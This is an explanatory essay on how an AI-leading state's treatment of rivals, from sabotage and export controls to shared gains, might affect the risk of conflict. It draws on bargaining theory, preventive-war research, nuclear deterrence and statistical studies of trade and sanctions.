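# How AI-leading states' treatment of rivals affects the risk of conflict

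## What is an AI lead, and how can a leader treat its rivals?

An AI lead is the margin by which the AI capability and computing power of one state and its companies exceed a rival's. The United States holds a modest lead over China. A leading state can shut its rivals out of the technology and the wealth it brings, or give them a share of both. Scholars and officials disagree about which choice makes conflict more likely. No state has yet held an overwhelming AI lead, so they argue from theory, history and the short record of US-Chinese competition over chips and models.

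A country can lead in AI economically, militarily, or in how fast its AI improves, and it may have one of these leads without the others. An economic lead means that a country produces more, or more cheaply, because its firms use better AI or use it more widely. A military lead means better weapons, intelligence, planning or cyberattacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some strategists worry that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would remove the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such systems even if a superintelligence ran them.

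The least familiar kind of lead is in the speed of progress. AI systems already do much of the engineering work on their successors, so the country with the best systems might improve them fastest and pull further ahead. Some writers expect this to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival and stay in that position. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

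### How large is the gap in 2026?

Most measurements express the gap as a length of time. The tester matches a Chinese model with an American model of roughly equal ability and counts the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared countries using models from as late as December 2025 and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen.

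Newer figures mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer. This roughly approximates a comparison between China and the United States, because the strongest American models are closed and Chinese companies lead the open-weight category, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, from January to May 2026.

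Those two numbers seem inconsistent. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months of progress. The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule, which counts an open model as caught up once its score is no longer statistically significantly below an earlier closed model's. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher, the lag is six months.

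The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, did about as well as American models four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack through a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched an American model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index by October. The two institutes use different tests, so the later figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

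The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of AISI. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of an American model six months older. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The gap varied widely between tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of high-school competition mathematics, close to the 99.5% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only 41.7% to Mythos Preview's 80.1% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in a different programming language.

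The size of an AI lead therefore depends largely on the test used to measure it. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between the US and China "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, tied a leading OpenAI model in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote on answers. But that same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was tested on 41 software flaws and could not use any of them to run its own code on the target. The most capable models succeeded on an average of 20.

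Public benchmarks may make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that they understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune harder to the public tests. The leading American companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so outside institutes cannot test them. A fair reading of the evidence is a lag of six or seven months, with a wider gap on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Graylin, a technology executive who argues against Washington's present strategy, puts the lag at two to three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which is less than any of the estimates above.

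Even a good estimate of an AI lead in months is a poor guide to national power. How much a month matters depends on the pace of progress. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with two American models in April 2026, and a rival two months behind at such a moment may be worse off than one six months behind in a quiet year. Power also depends on whether a state puts its models to use. Graylin points out that accrediting a model for American national-security work can take more than twelve months, which is longer than the entire measured gap. He cites reports that planners of recent American operations against Iran relied on a model 20 months old. Both the United States and China also have other sources of strength. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026),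 while China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin.

Rendall and colleagues see this uncertainty as dangerous. Governments can count planes and missiles, but AI is harder to measure, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Each could then enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning.

### The range of treatment

What would the leader do with its lead? The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* puts this question to Americans who want to race China to human-level AI, and supposes that they win by a year or two. The candidates it considers include mass hacking of Chinese AI programmes, air strikes to enforce a ban, licensing the technology to Beijing, and doing nothing while the economy grows. A fuller range, from harshest to most generous, looks like this:

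| Treatment | What the leader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Damages the rival's programme | Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant |
| Denial of chips and models | Forbids sales or withholds access | The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022 |
| Sale on conditions | Sells, with limits on quality, quantity or use | Washington later allowed sales to China of one Nvidia chip, the H200 |
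| Shared gains | Passes on money, services, computing power or models, and keeps control of the technology | Under Atoms for Peace, announced in 1953, the United States supplied research reactors and fuel to other countries |
| Shared control | Gives the rival a say over the technology itself | The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under an international authority; the Soviet Union refused |
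| Reconstruction | Rebuilds the rival's economy and institutions | The United States did this in Japan after 1945 |

Sabotage and denial are forms of exclusion, which means keeping a rival from the technology, markets or gains that come with the lead. Inclusion means giving a rival access to any of these, with or without conditions, and ranges from a conditional sale to shared control. Reconstruction goes further, with the leader rebuilding the economy and institutions of a defeated or outpaced rival. The examples in the lower half of the table come from nuclear and post-war history because no AI leader has tried those policies with a rival on a comparable scale.

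In practice, some policies fall between exclusion and inclusion. Selling a rival the second-best chip, for example, gives it more access than a ban would but less than free trade would. The outcome also depends on the rival's choices. After the US allowed sales of H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to seek approval before buying them, and Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold.

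### What counts as conflict

Conflict between states can be ranked by severity, from tariffs to nuclear war. The mildest form is economic retaliation, such as China's curbs on exports of rare-earth metals. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more severe and do damage without open force. Next is the militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, for example by staging a naval exercise as a warning. Statistical studies usually count these disputes, and generally include wars among them. War is the most severe form, and political scientists conventionally set its threshold at about 1,000 battle deaths.

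A policy can raise the risk on one rung and lower it on another. Export controls might prompt retaliation against the leader's own supplies within weeks but leave the rival less able to wage war a decade later. A generous sale might calm a trade dispute but give the rival's hackers better tools. A leader that sabotages a rival's data centres is already on the second rung, even if it hopes to prevent conflict on a higher one. Anyone who claims that exclusion causes or prevents conflict should therefore specify which rung and what period they mean.

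### Two claims about exclusion

Critics of exclusion argue that it breeds fear and resentment. A government shut out of a technology it thinks will decide its future may expect to grow steadily weaker, which gives it a reason to fight early (the logic of preventive war). Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war. They add that fears of a first strike, even unfounded ones, could make states quick to attack. Resentment adds a separate risk, because people who feel humiliated may accept losses that no cool calculation would justify. Critics also object that a rival that cannot buy American chips builds its own, which Graylin warns leaves Washington with less leverage in later negotiations.

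Defenders of exclusion focus on a rival's capabilities because its intentions can change with a new leader or a bad crisis. They argue that a state without the means to fight has little hope of winning a war, however angry it is, and knows this. On this view, a weak rival's resentment is tolerable, while generosity towards a hostile government helps fund the weapons it will later use. A lead also provides time to prepare defences. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which those with access to the best systems can fix their own weaknesses before the same capabilities spread without safeguards. Even Graylin concedes that in a direct conflict, export controls could give the United States time to adapt, coordinate with allies and harden its military.

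Whether excluding a rival makes conflict less likely depends largely on whether the rival's hostility changes with how the leader treats it, whether denial really holds it back, and how large the gap is. A country six or seven months behind can still fight, especially if it has nuclear weapons, so the case for exclusion has to rest on the gap growing much larger, or at least on preventing the rival from closing it. If the gap does grow, critics expect fear to be greatest while it is growing. Both sides could therefore be right, since exclusion could raise the risk of conflict while the gap grows and lower it once the gap is large.

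### An outpaced state is not a defeated one

Researchers cannot test these claims directly, because the situation they describe has not happened. They have to draw on related evidence about how trade and sanctions affected relations between states, how long harsh and lenient peace settlements lasted, and how Germany and Japan behaved after losing wars. The evidence from peace settlements is useful only to the extent that a state that has fallen behind in AI resembles one that has lost a war.

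The two are alike in some respects. Both have lost standing relative to another power, face terms that the other power largely sets, and have to guess what it will do with its advantage. Findings about resentment and mistrust might therefore carry over fairly well.

Findings about what the stronger side can do will carry over much less, because a state that falls behind in AI has not been defeated in war or occupied. Defeat settles who is stronger, but governments can dispute an AI gap, with one pointing to the 2.7% and the other to the 41 software flaws. The occupiers of Japan after 1945 could draft a constitution and break up landed estates. An AI leader could offer China money or computing power but would have no authority over Chinese institutions, so full reconstruction would need Beijing's consent.

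Nuclear weapons make the largest difference to how a leader can treat its rivals. Germany in 1919 could do little more than protest against the peace terms imposed on it, but a nuclear-armed rival can threaten to destroy the leader's cities. That threat limits how harshly the leader dares to act and makes any misjudgement far more dangerous.

The closest precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when one state held a great technological lead over a rival it had not defeated or occupied. The monopoly lasted four years. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, but *'Winning' AI Arms Races* remarks that this was never going to happen. Unlike the Soviet Union during the monopoly, China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which it has had since 1964.

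## Why might a rival fight before it falls too far behind?

Political scientists have long had an explanation for why a declining state might start a preventive war, even against a stronger opponent. For a state that is losing ground in AI, whether attacking the leader makes sense depends on what would happen to it if it waited, and so partly on how the leader would treat it.

### Why bargaining can fail

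James Fearon set out the standard account of why states go to war in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville in a war. If Weakville hands over 80% of what they are disputing, each side gets roughly what it could have expected from fighting, without the destruction.

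Fearon gave two main reasons why governments still fight. One is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff. The Soviet Union reportedly made a few fighter planes look like many by having them circle back over its military parades. AI offers many opportunities for similar deception. Delaney notes that satellites can give a fair idea of a data centre's capacity but reveal little about the algorithms it runs.

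The other reason is a commitment problem. Two sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have the power and the motive to break it, and no world government exists to enforce it. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the danger to large, fast shifts in power. When power shifts slowly, the two sides can renegotiate as they go.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a leader and a rival divide gains worth 1 each year. Both care a little less about the future than the present, so next year's gains count for 0.9, the following year's for 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is therefore worth 10. The leader is about to pull far ahead.

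If the rival fights now, it has a 40% chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 a year to the war. War is therefore worth 0.3 a year to the rival, or 3 in all, and 0.5 a year to the leader, or 5 in all. Together they get 8 of a possible 10, and the war destroys the other 2.

If the rival waits, the most it can get is all of this year's gains, which are worth 1, because from next year the leader will be so strong that it won't have to offer anything. Fighting now is worth 3 to the rival, so it fights. The leader would gladly share enough of its gains to avoid the war, but this year's gains are too small, and the rival will have no way to make the leader share in later years.

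Now suppose the leader could guarantee the rival a share, *g*, of every later year. The later years are worth 9 in total, so waiting would give the rival 1 + 9*g*. This equals the value of war, 3, when *g* is about 22%, so a guaranteed share of that size removes the rival's motive to fight. The leader gets 7 instead of 5.

The less the rival trusts the leader, the larger the share the leader must promise. If the rival sees only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its promise, the share has to double to 44%. An honest leader then ends up with 5, the same as it would get from a war. If the rival trusted it any less, an honest leader would do better to fight than to give up the share needed for peace. A dishonest leader would promise any share, so the rival has reason to doubt both kinds of leader.

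The speed of the shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war fell in yearly steps from 40% to 33%, 25%, 16% and finally 10%, when war would gain it nothing. The rival would end up as weak as it would after a sudden drop, but it would have no reason to fight along the way. Each year the leader could give it a large enough share of that year's gains to prevent war, because the rival would still be strong enough the next year to demand another share.

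A leader can also prevent war by making the rival too weak to gain from fighting. If the rival's chance of winning were already below 20%, fighting would be worth less than 1, and the rival would wait however badly it expected the leader to treat it. Defenders of exclusion rely on this argument, but measures such as chip bans take years to weaken a rival, so it has time to fight before they take full effect.

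### Why AI could make the problem worse

Governments keep many of their agreements because breaking them can lose them trade and allies. Delaney points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties, so its earlier promises would not bind it. He thinks a country that was the only one to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would more likely than not gain such an advantage.

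Rivals may fight early because they fear how the leader would behave after winning. Delaney argues that if the winner could somehow guarantee to leave other countries alone and share its new wealth, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise consider preventive war especially plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

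Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. A government races because it believes the winner will dominate, but a rival that shares this belief has a reason to attack before the race ends.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems build ever better AI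 systems.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think preventive action is so likely that governments should build a strategy around it. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, a state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it would expect rivals to wreck the programme, by anything from covert interference to strikes on data centres.

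They use this argument against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot a large compound in the desert, and rivals could attack it. They write that supporters of such a project assume other countries would accept permanent inferiority, or even the risk of everyone's death. They also expect states to break any AI treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

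In the worked example, the threat of sabotage would stop the shift in power before it happened, so the rival would never have to rely on the leader's word. But this works only if the rival notices in time that the leader is close to a breakthrough, the sabotage succeeds, and the leader absorbs the damage without hitting back harder. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviews the arguments for and against this kind of deterrence. In its account, the case for deterrence starts from the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If Beijing expects a smaller loss, its threat to attack is much less believable.

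Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, raises another difficulty in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A state would lose very little by attempting some attacks on AI programmes, such as cyberattacks. It may try one even if it will probably fail, so good defences may not deter it. The victim may also be unable to prove who attacked it, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Both problems make low-level sabotage more likely, and each successful or suspected attack could start a cycle of retaliation. MAIM might therefore reduce the risk of one side gaining dominance while raising the risk of smaller clashes.

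Other proposals aim to make attacks less useful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. This advice conflicts with MAIM, because a leader whose programme can survive sabotage has less reason to hold back. Resilience also makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not reassure a rival about its future.

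### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND try to answer this question systematically in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set aside whether AGI is technically achievable and examine how rapid progress towards it would affect relations between states. Jack Clark quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025). Each variable has a counterpart in the worked example.

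| Variable | In the worked example | What would make an attack on an AI programme more tempting |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | After this year the rival can secure nothing by its own strength | Sudden, large and lasting gains for the first state to reach AGI |
| How well an attack would work | The 40% chance of winning | A programme that depends on a few exposed data centres |
| What an attack would cost | 0.1 a year | Cheap methods that the victim cannot easily trace |
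| Whether conflict seems inevitable | The share the rival expects after the shift | A leader that seems likely to make extreme demands once it is stronger |

The last row covers the leader's treatment of its rivals, including open war and what RAND researchers call "excessive coercive demands". A government that expects such demands has less to lose by fighting early. But the other three variables can outweigh this one, so even a government that expects harsh treatment may decide that attacking is hopeless.

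Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same two findings.

The finding about monopolies is surprising because one might expect the state that is behind to be more desperate. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess what the technology is worth, whereas a follower would have to gamble on something nobody had yet seen in use. The state with AGI may also believe that its new capabilities would make an attack easier and more likely to succeed.

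If the finding is right, the leader itself may start the fighting. A leader that wants to keep its rivals from ever catching up has to stop each one that gets close, and it may turn to force if export controls fail. A leader willing to let others catch up doesn't have this reason to attack. Even a leader without a monopoly could be tempted to attack. One recent American proposal would have Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to AGI first.

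The low estimate applies only to war. Mueller's definition of a preventive attack also includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and threats against researchers or investors. Governments have used or considered nearly all of these methods against other countries' nuclear programmes. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of how often states might try something less drastic than war.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

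The argument for preventive war assumes that the loser of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy. Fearon doubts this for any state with well-protected nuclear weapons. Such weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon considers this their main effect, and in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo it. North Korea has a tiny economy, 7% as many people as the United States and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or force it to disarm.

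Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government usually cares most about its own survival.

To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right with no chance of a realistic rehearsal, and Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success. The rival could make the task harder by building decoys or, if AI made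 submarines easy to find at sea, by moving them to large inland lakes. Even a perfect missile shield would not protect against a bomb smuggled in by boat. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that American missile defences could not stop, partly because it is concerned about those defences.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear deterrent can substitute for a promise from the leader. The rival in the worked example fights because it will soon be unable to secure anything for itself. If its nuclear weapons let it keep 22% of later gains, it could wait without having to trust the leader.

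However, a threat to destroy cities with nuclear weapons is much less believable in a dispute over access to chips than when the state's survival is at stake. A government with a secure deterrent could therefore stop fearing conquest but still fear that its country will become poor and unimportant. Fearon also accepts that AI might help a state seize less vital territory, and that a nuclear state could take dangerous steps to restore a deterrent it thought was weakening. States without nuclear weapons don't have even this limited protection.

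Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can know what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to this kind of argument that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it, and racing to build it would make little sense either. Estimates vary widely even among people who follow the subject closely. Delaney puts the chance that a lone superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage at over 50%, while a reader who had looked into the question told him it was under 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to prevent.

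Fearon's arguments are strongest against the idea of a reliable first strike, because the rival can keep adding countermeasures and the leader can never test its plan. But a frightened government acts on what it believes AI could do, even if Fearon is right about what AI could actually do.

### Would leaders believe in the danger?

Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slow to fight over it. One of Delaney's readers expects AI to keep looking like a harmless commercial product while its military uses develop gradually and out of sight. China's leaders might not want to attack even if they took AGI seriously. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the Americans develop it first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by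 a private company.

Some leaders already speak as if winning the AI race would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is weak evidence that he expects the winner to dominate the world, and weaker evidence that he would fight to stop a rival from doing so. But if the Chinese government took the slogan literally, it would have reason to worry about an American victory.

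According to the RAND study, preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to arrive quickly and last. Clark therefore thinks that warning governments about the power of AI may make attacks more likely, even though governments can hardly prepare for something they don't understand. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could also make the pressure to attack especially strong, or could instead discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

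Sarah Kreps, in the collection she wrote with colleagues, thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She suggests that a fast and transparent race might be safer because governments would form a shared view of where they stood. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety. The bargaining model partly supports both views. Transparency reduces the risk that two governments misjudge each other's strength, but a faster shift in power leaves less time to negotiate and makes the commitment problem worse. If governments could achieve transparency without speed, they would avoid both problems.

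### Would an attack achieve anything?

The worked example assumes that war settles the matter for good, but a real attack on an AI programme might only delay the programme. Rendall and colleagues question whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and bombing data centres would leave the researchers and much of their knowledge in place. The victim could rebuild, probably with better protection and a stronger desire to win.

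Suppose war merely delayed the leader, and the rival gained the same 0.3 a year only until the leader recovered. If recovery took three years, the war would be worth about 0.8, and the rival would do better to wait. Fighting would become the better choice only if the benefit lasted at least four years. A close follower might need less time, however. If China is six or seven months behind, an attack that set American companies back a year could put China in front. An attack is therefore more tempting while the rival is close enough to use the delay than after it has fallen far behind.

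RAND's researchers recommend making such attacks less rewarding by spreading AI development across many protected data centres, with spare capacity in case some are lost. That costs money and may slow the leader down. Mueller adds that an attacker can choose among many targets, including chip factories, power lines and individual researchers, so protecting only some of them may achieve little.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes show that an ordinary military can hit data centres and that a government at war may treat an American company's computers as a target.

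Iran's strikes on sites in third countries are poor evidence that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Iran was already in a conflict with other causes, and nothing suggests that it was trying to stop the United States from reaching AGI. It had no nuclear weapons and was not a serious competitor in AI. Attacking data centres on American soil would also have been a much bigger step.

Mueller warned in 2025 that AI facilities could come under attack in wars that were not about AI. His example was a war over Taiwan, in which China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to the tension over the island and make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

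## Does cutting off a rival's trade make war more likely?

A state with an AI lead can exclude its rivals by refusing to sell to them. Governments have cut off one another's trade for centuries, so there is far more evidence about this than about AI. In the bargaining model, lost trade makes fighting more attractive to a rival because it has less to lose from a war and may expect a poorer future if it stays at peace. But lost trade can also leave the rival with less money, fuel and technology to fight with.

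### How trade could affect the risk of war

The oldest theory is that trade prevents war because a country that attacks its trading partner loses customers and suppliers, and the firms that stand to lose business will press their government to keep the peace. Polachek (2007), in *How trade affects international interactions*, traces this theory to Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that peace is the natural effect of trade. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, examined it for the years 1885 to 1992, alongside the effects of democracy and international organisations. They measured the tie between two countries by how much the less dependent one relied on their trade, because that country is freer to fight.

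Other scholars think dependence creates vulnerability. The political scientist Katherine Barbieri found that, between 1870 and 1938, pairs of states with very close trade ties were more likely to get into militarised disputes. Trade gives countries something to quarrel over, and if one side needs it more, the other can exploit that. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks for payments, data and components tend to run through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can spy on its rivals or cut them off, as happened when the payment-messaging network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

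Dale Copeland tries to reconcile these views in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that a state that depends on trade will be peaceful if it expects the trade to continue, but dangerous if it expects to lose it. Suppose a dependent state values continued trade at 10, losing that trade at -20, and going to war at -5. If it sees a 90% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 9 - 2 = 7, which is better than war. If it sees only a 40% chance, peace is worth 4 - 12 = -8, which is worse than war. A less dependent state might value continued trade at 2 and losing it at -4. If war is still worth -5, that state would prefer peace even if it were certain to lose all its trade.

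If Copeland is right, a leader can provoke a dependent rival while trade continues, just by convincing it that trade will soon stop. The leader can also reassure the rival without selling it more. In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland applies the same theory to American foreign policy from the Revolution to the present rivalry with China.

### What the trade statistics show

Most statistical studies compare pairs of countries year by year, and they usually find that pairs that trade more have fewer disputes. Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019) quotes one of the larger analyses, by the economists Lee and Pyun, which used 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000. They found that more trade between two countries significantly promotes peace, and that the effect is greater for neighbours, who have more occasion to fight.

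The effect may be small. In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) estimates that doubling trade is associated with a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a dispute, roughly a tenth of the overall rate of 0.44%. He used 267,344 observations from 1976 to 2014, of which 1,178 involved a dispute and only 90 involved a war.

That estimate is for two democracies. Ito found that the link was weaker or almost absent when one of the countries was authoritarian, and he found no link between two authoritarian states. He argues that voters and firms can punish an elected government for fighting a valuable customer, whereas voters can't remove the government of a one-party state such as China. If so, trade between the United States and China reduces the risk of war less than the general finding suggests, and cutting it would increase that risk less.

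Trade may also be a proxy for other causes of peace. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests were all associated with fewer disputes, and that together they accounted for the peace that others attribute to democracy. Financial ties might also help governments avoid miscalculation. A government that visibly loses investment because of its threats shows that it is serious without having to move troops.

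The main dispute in this literature is about reverse causation. Firms avoid countries they expect their own government to fight, so trade would be low before many conflicts even if trade did nothing to prevent them. In a 2004 article, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effect of trade on conflict and the effect of conflict on trade together, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict.

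Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied that this kind of analysis had not properly accounted for size and distance. Large countries and close neighbours trade more with each other, and they also fight more. Leaving out size and distance will therefore make trade appear to cause conflicts that result from them. When Hegre and colleagues corrected for both, trade was again associated with peace. Goenner, in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, also concluded that trade and conflict affect each other. He used instruments, which are factors that change how much two countries trade but should have no other influence on whether they fight.

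Good instruments are hard to find. Ito re-ran an influential 2008 analysis by Philippe Martin and colleagues, which used trade preferences for poor countries as one of its instruments. He found impossible values in the data, such as a 5 or an 8 where only 0, 1 or 2 made sense. When he corrected them, the method stopped giving meaningful results and he abandoned it. He instead compared disputes with the previous year's trade and still found a link between the two. This is weaker protection against reverse causation, since firms can anticipate trouble more than a year ahead.

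Martin and colleagues also reported that trade with the rest of the world makes a country more likely to fight any one partner, because it can replace what it loses. Lee and Pyun found that such trade makes a country less likely to fight. The disagreement matters for exclusion because a rival that loses access to the leader's market will look for other suppliers. If Martin and colleagues are right, a rival that finds new suppliers will have less to fear from a war with the leader.

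Overall, the evidence suggests that trade modestly reduces the risk of conflict, at least between democracies. But these studies mostly measure how much countries trade, whatever the reason, and a government that deliberately cuts off trade with a rival also shows hostility. Research on economic sanctions is closer to that situation.

### Do sanctions lead to fighting?

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, studied sanctions from 1948 to 1998 and found that military force was significantly more likely after a country imposed them, especially if that country was a democracy. They suggest that elected leaders design sanctions to cost their own voters little, so the target doubts their resolve and refuses to give in. The leaders have committed themselves publicly and cannot easily back down, so the dispute escalates.

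Sanctions may also invite attacks by countries that had no part in them. Peterson and Drury (2011), in *Sanctioning violence*, studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and found that these third parties were more likely to take military action against a country under sanctions. They argue that sanctions mark a country as an acceptable target.

Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, found that militarised disputes followed 183 of 639 sanctions between 1971 and 2000, or 29%. The rate fell from 47% up to 1989 to 21% afterwards, although disputes followed about 93 sanctions in each period. Governments imposed sanctions nearly four times as often in the 1990s, at 40 a year compared with 10 before. Many of the extra sanctions probably concerned quarrels that nobody was going to fight over, so the lower rate may not mean that sanctions became safer.

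Venteicher also compared pairs of states with and without sanctions, while allowing for distance, relative power and democracy. His estimates for the 1990s imply that a sanction in one year raised the odds of a dispute in the next by about 30%. For the United States alone, the odds nearly tripled. He doubts that sanctions escalate by accident, and thinks that a government which cares enough about an issue tries less demanding measures before more demanding ones. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, for example, led the UN Security Council to impose sanctions almost immediately and a coalition to go to war with Iraq in January 1991.

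### The selection problem

These figures cannot show how much sanctions raise the risk of war, because governments mostly impose sanctions on countries they are already quarrelling with, such as Iraq. Those are the countries they would be most likely to fight even without sanctions.

Comparing dispute rates between sanctioned and unsanctioned pairs of countries can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of countries, and 50 of them have a serious quarrel. Each quarrelling pair has a 20% chance of a military dispute, and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. Assume also that sanctions have no effect on these chances, and that governments impose them in 40 of the quarrelling pairs and 10 of the others. About 16% of the sanctioned pairs will then have a dispute, compared with 0.7% of the rest, so sanctions would appear to make disputes more than 20 times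 as likely.

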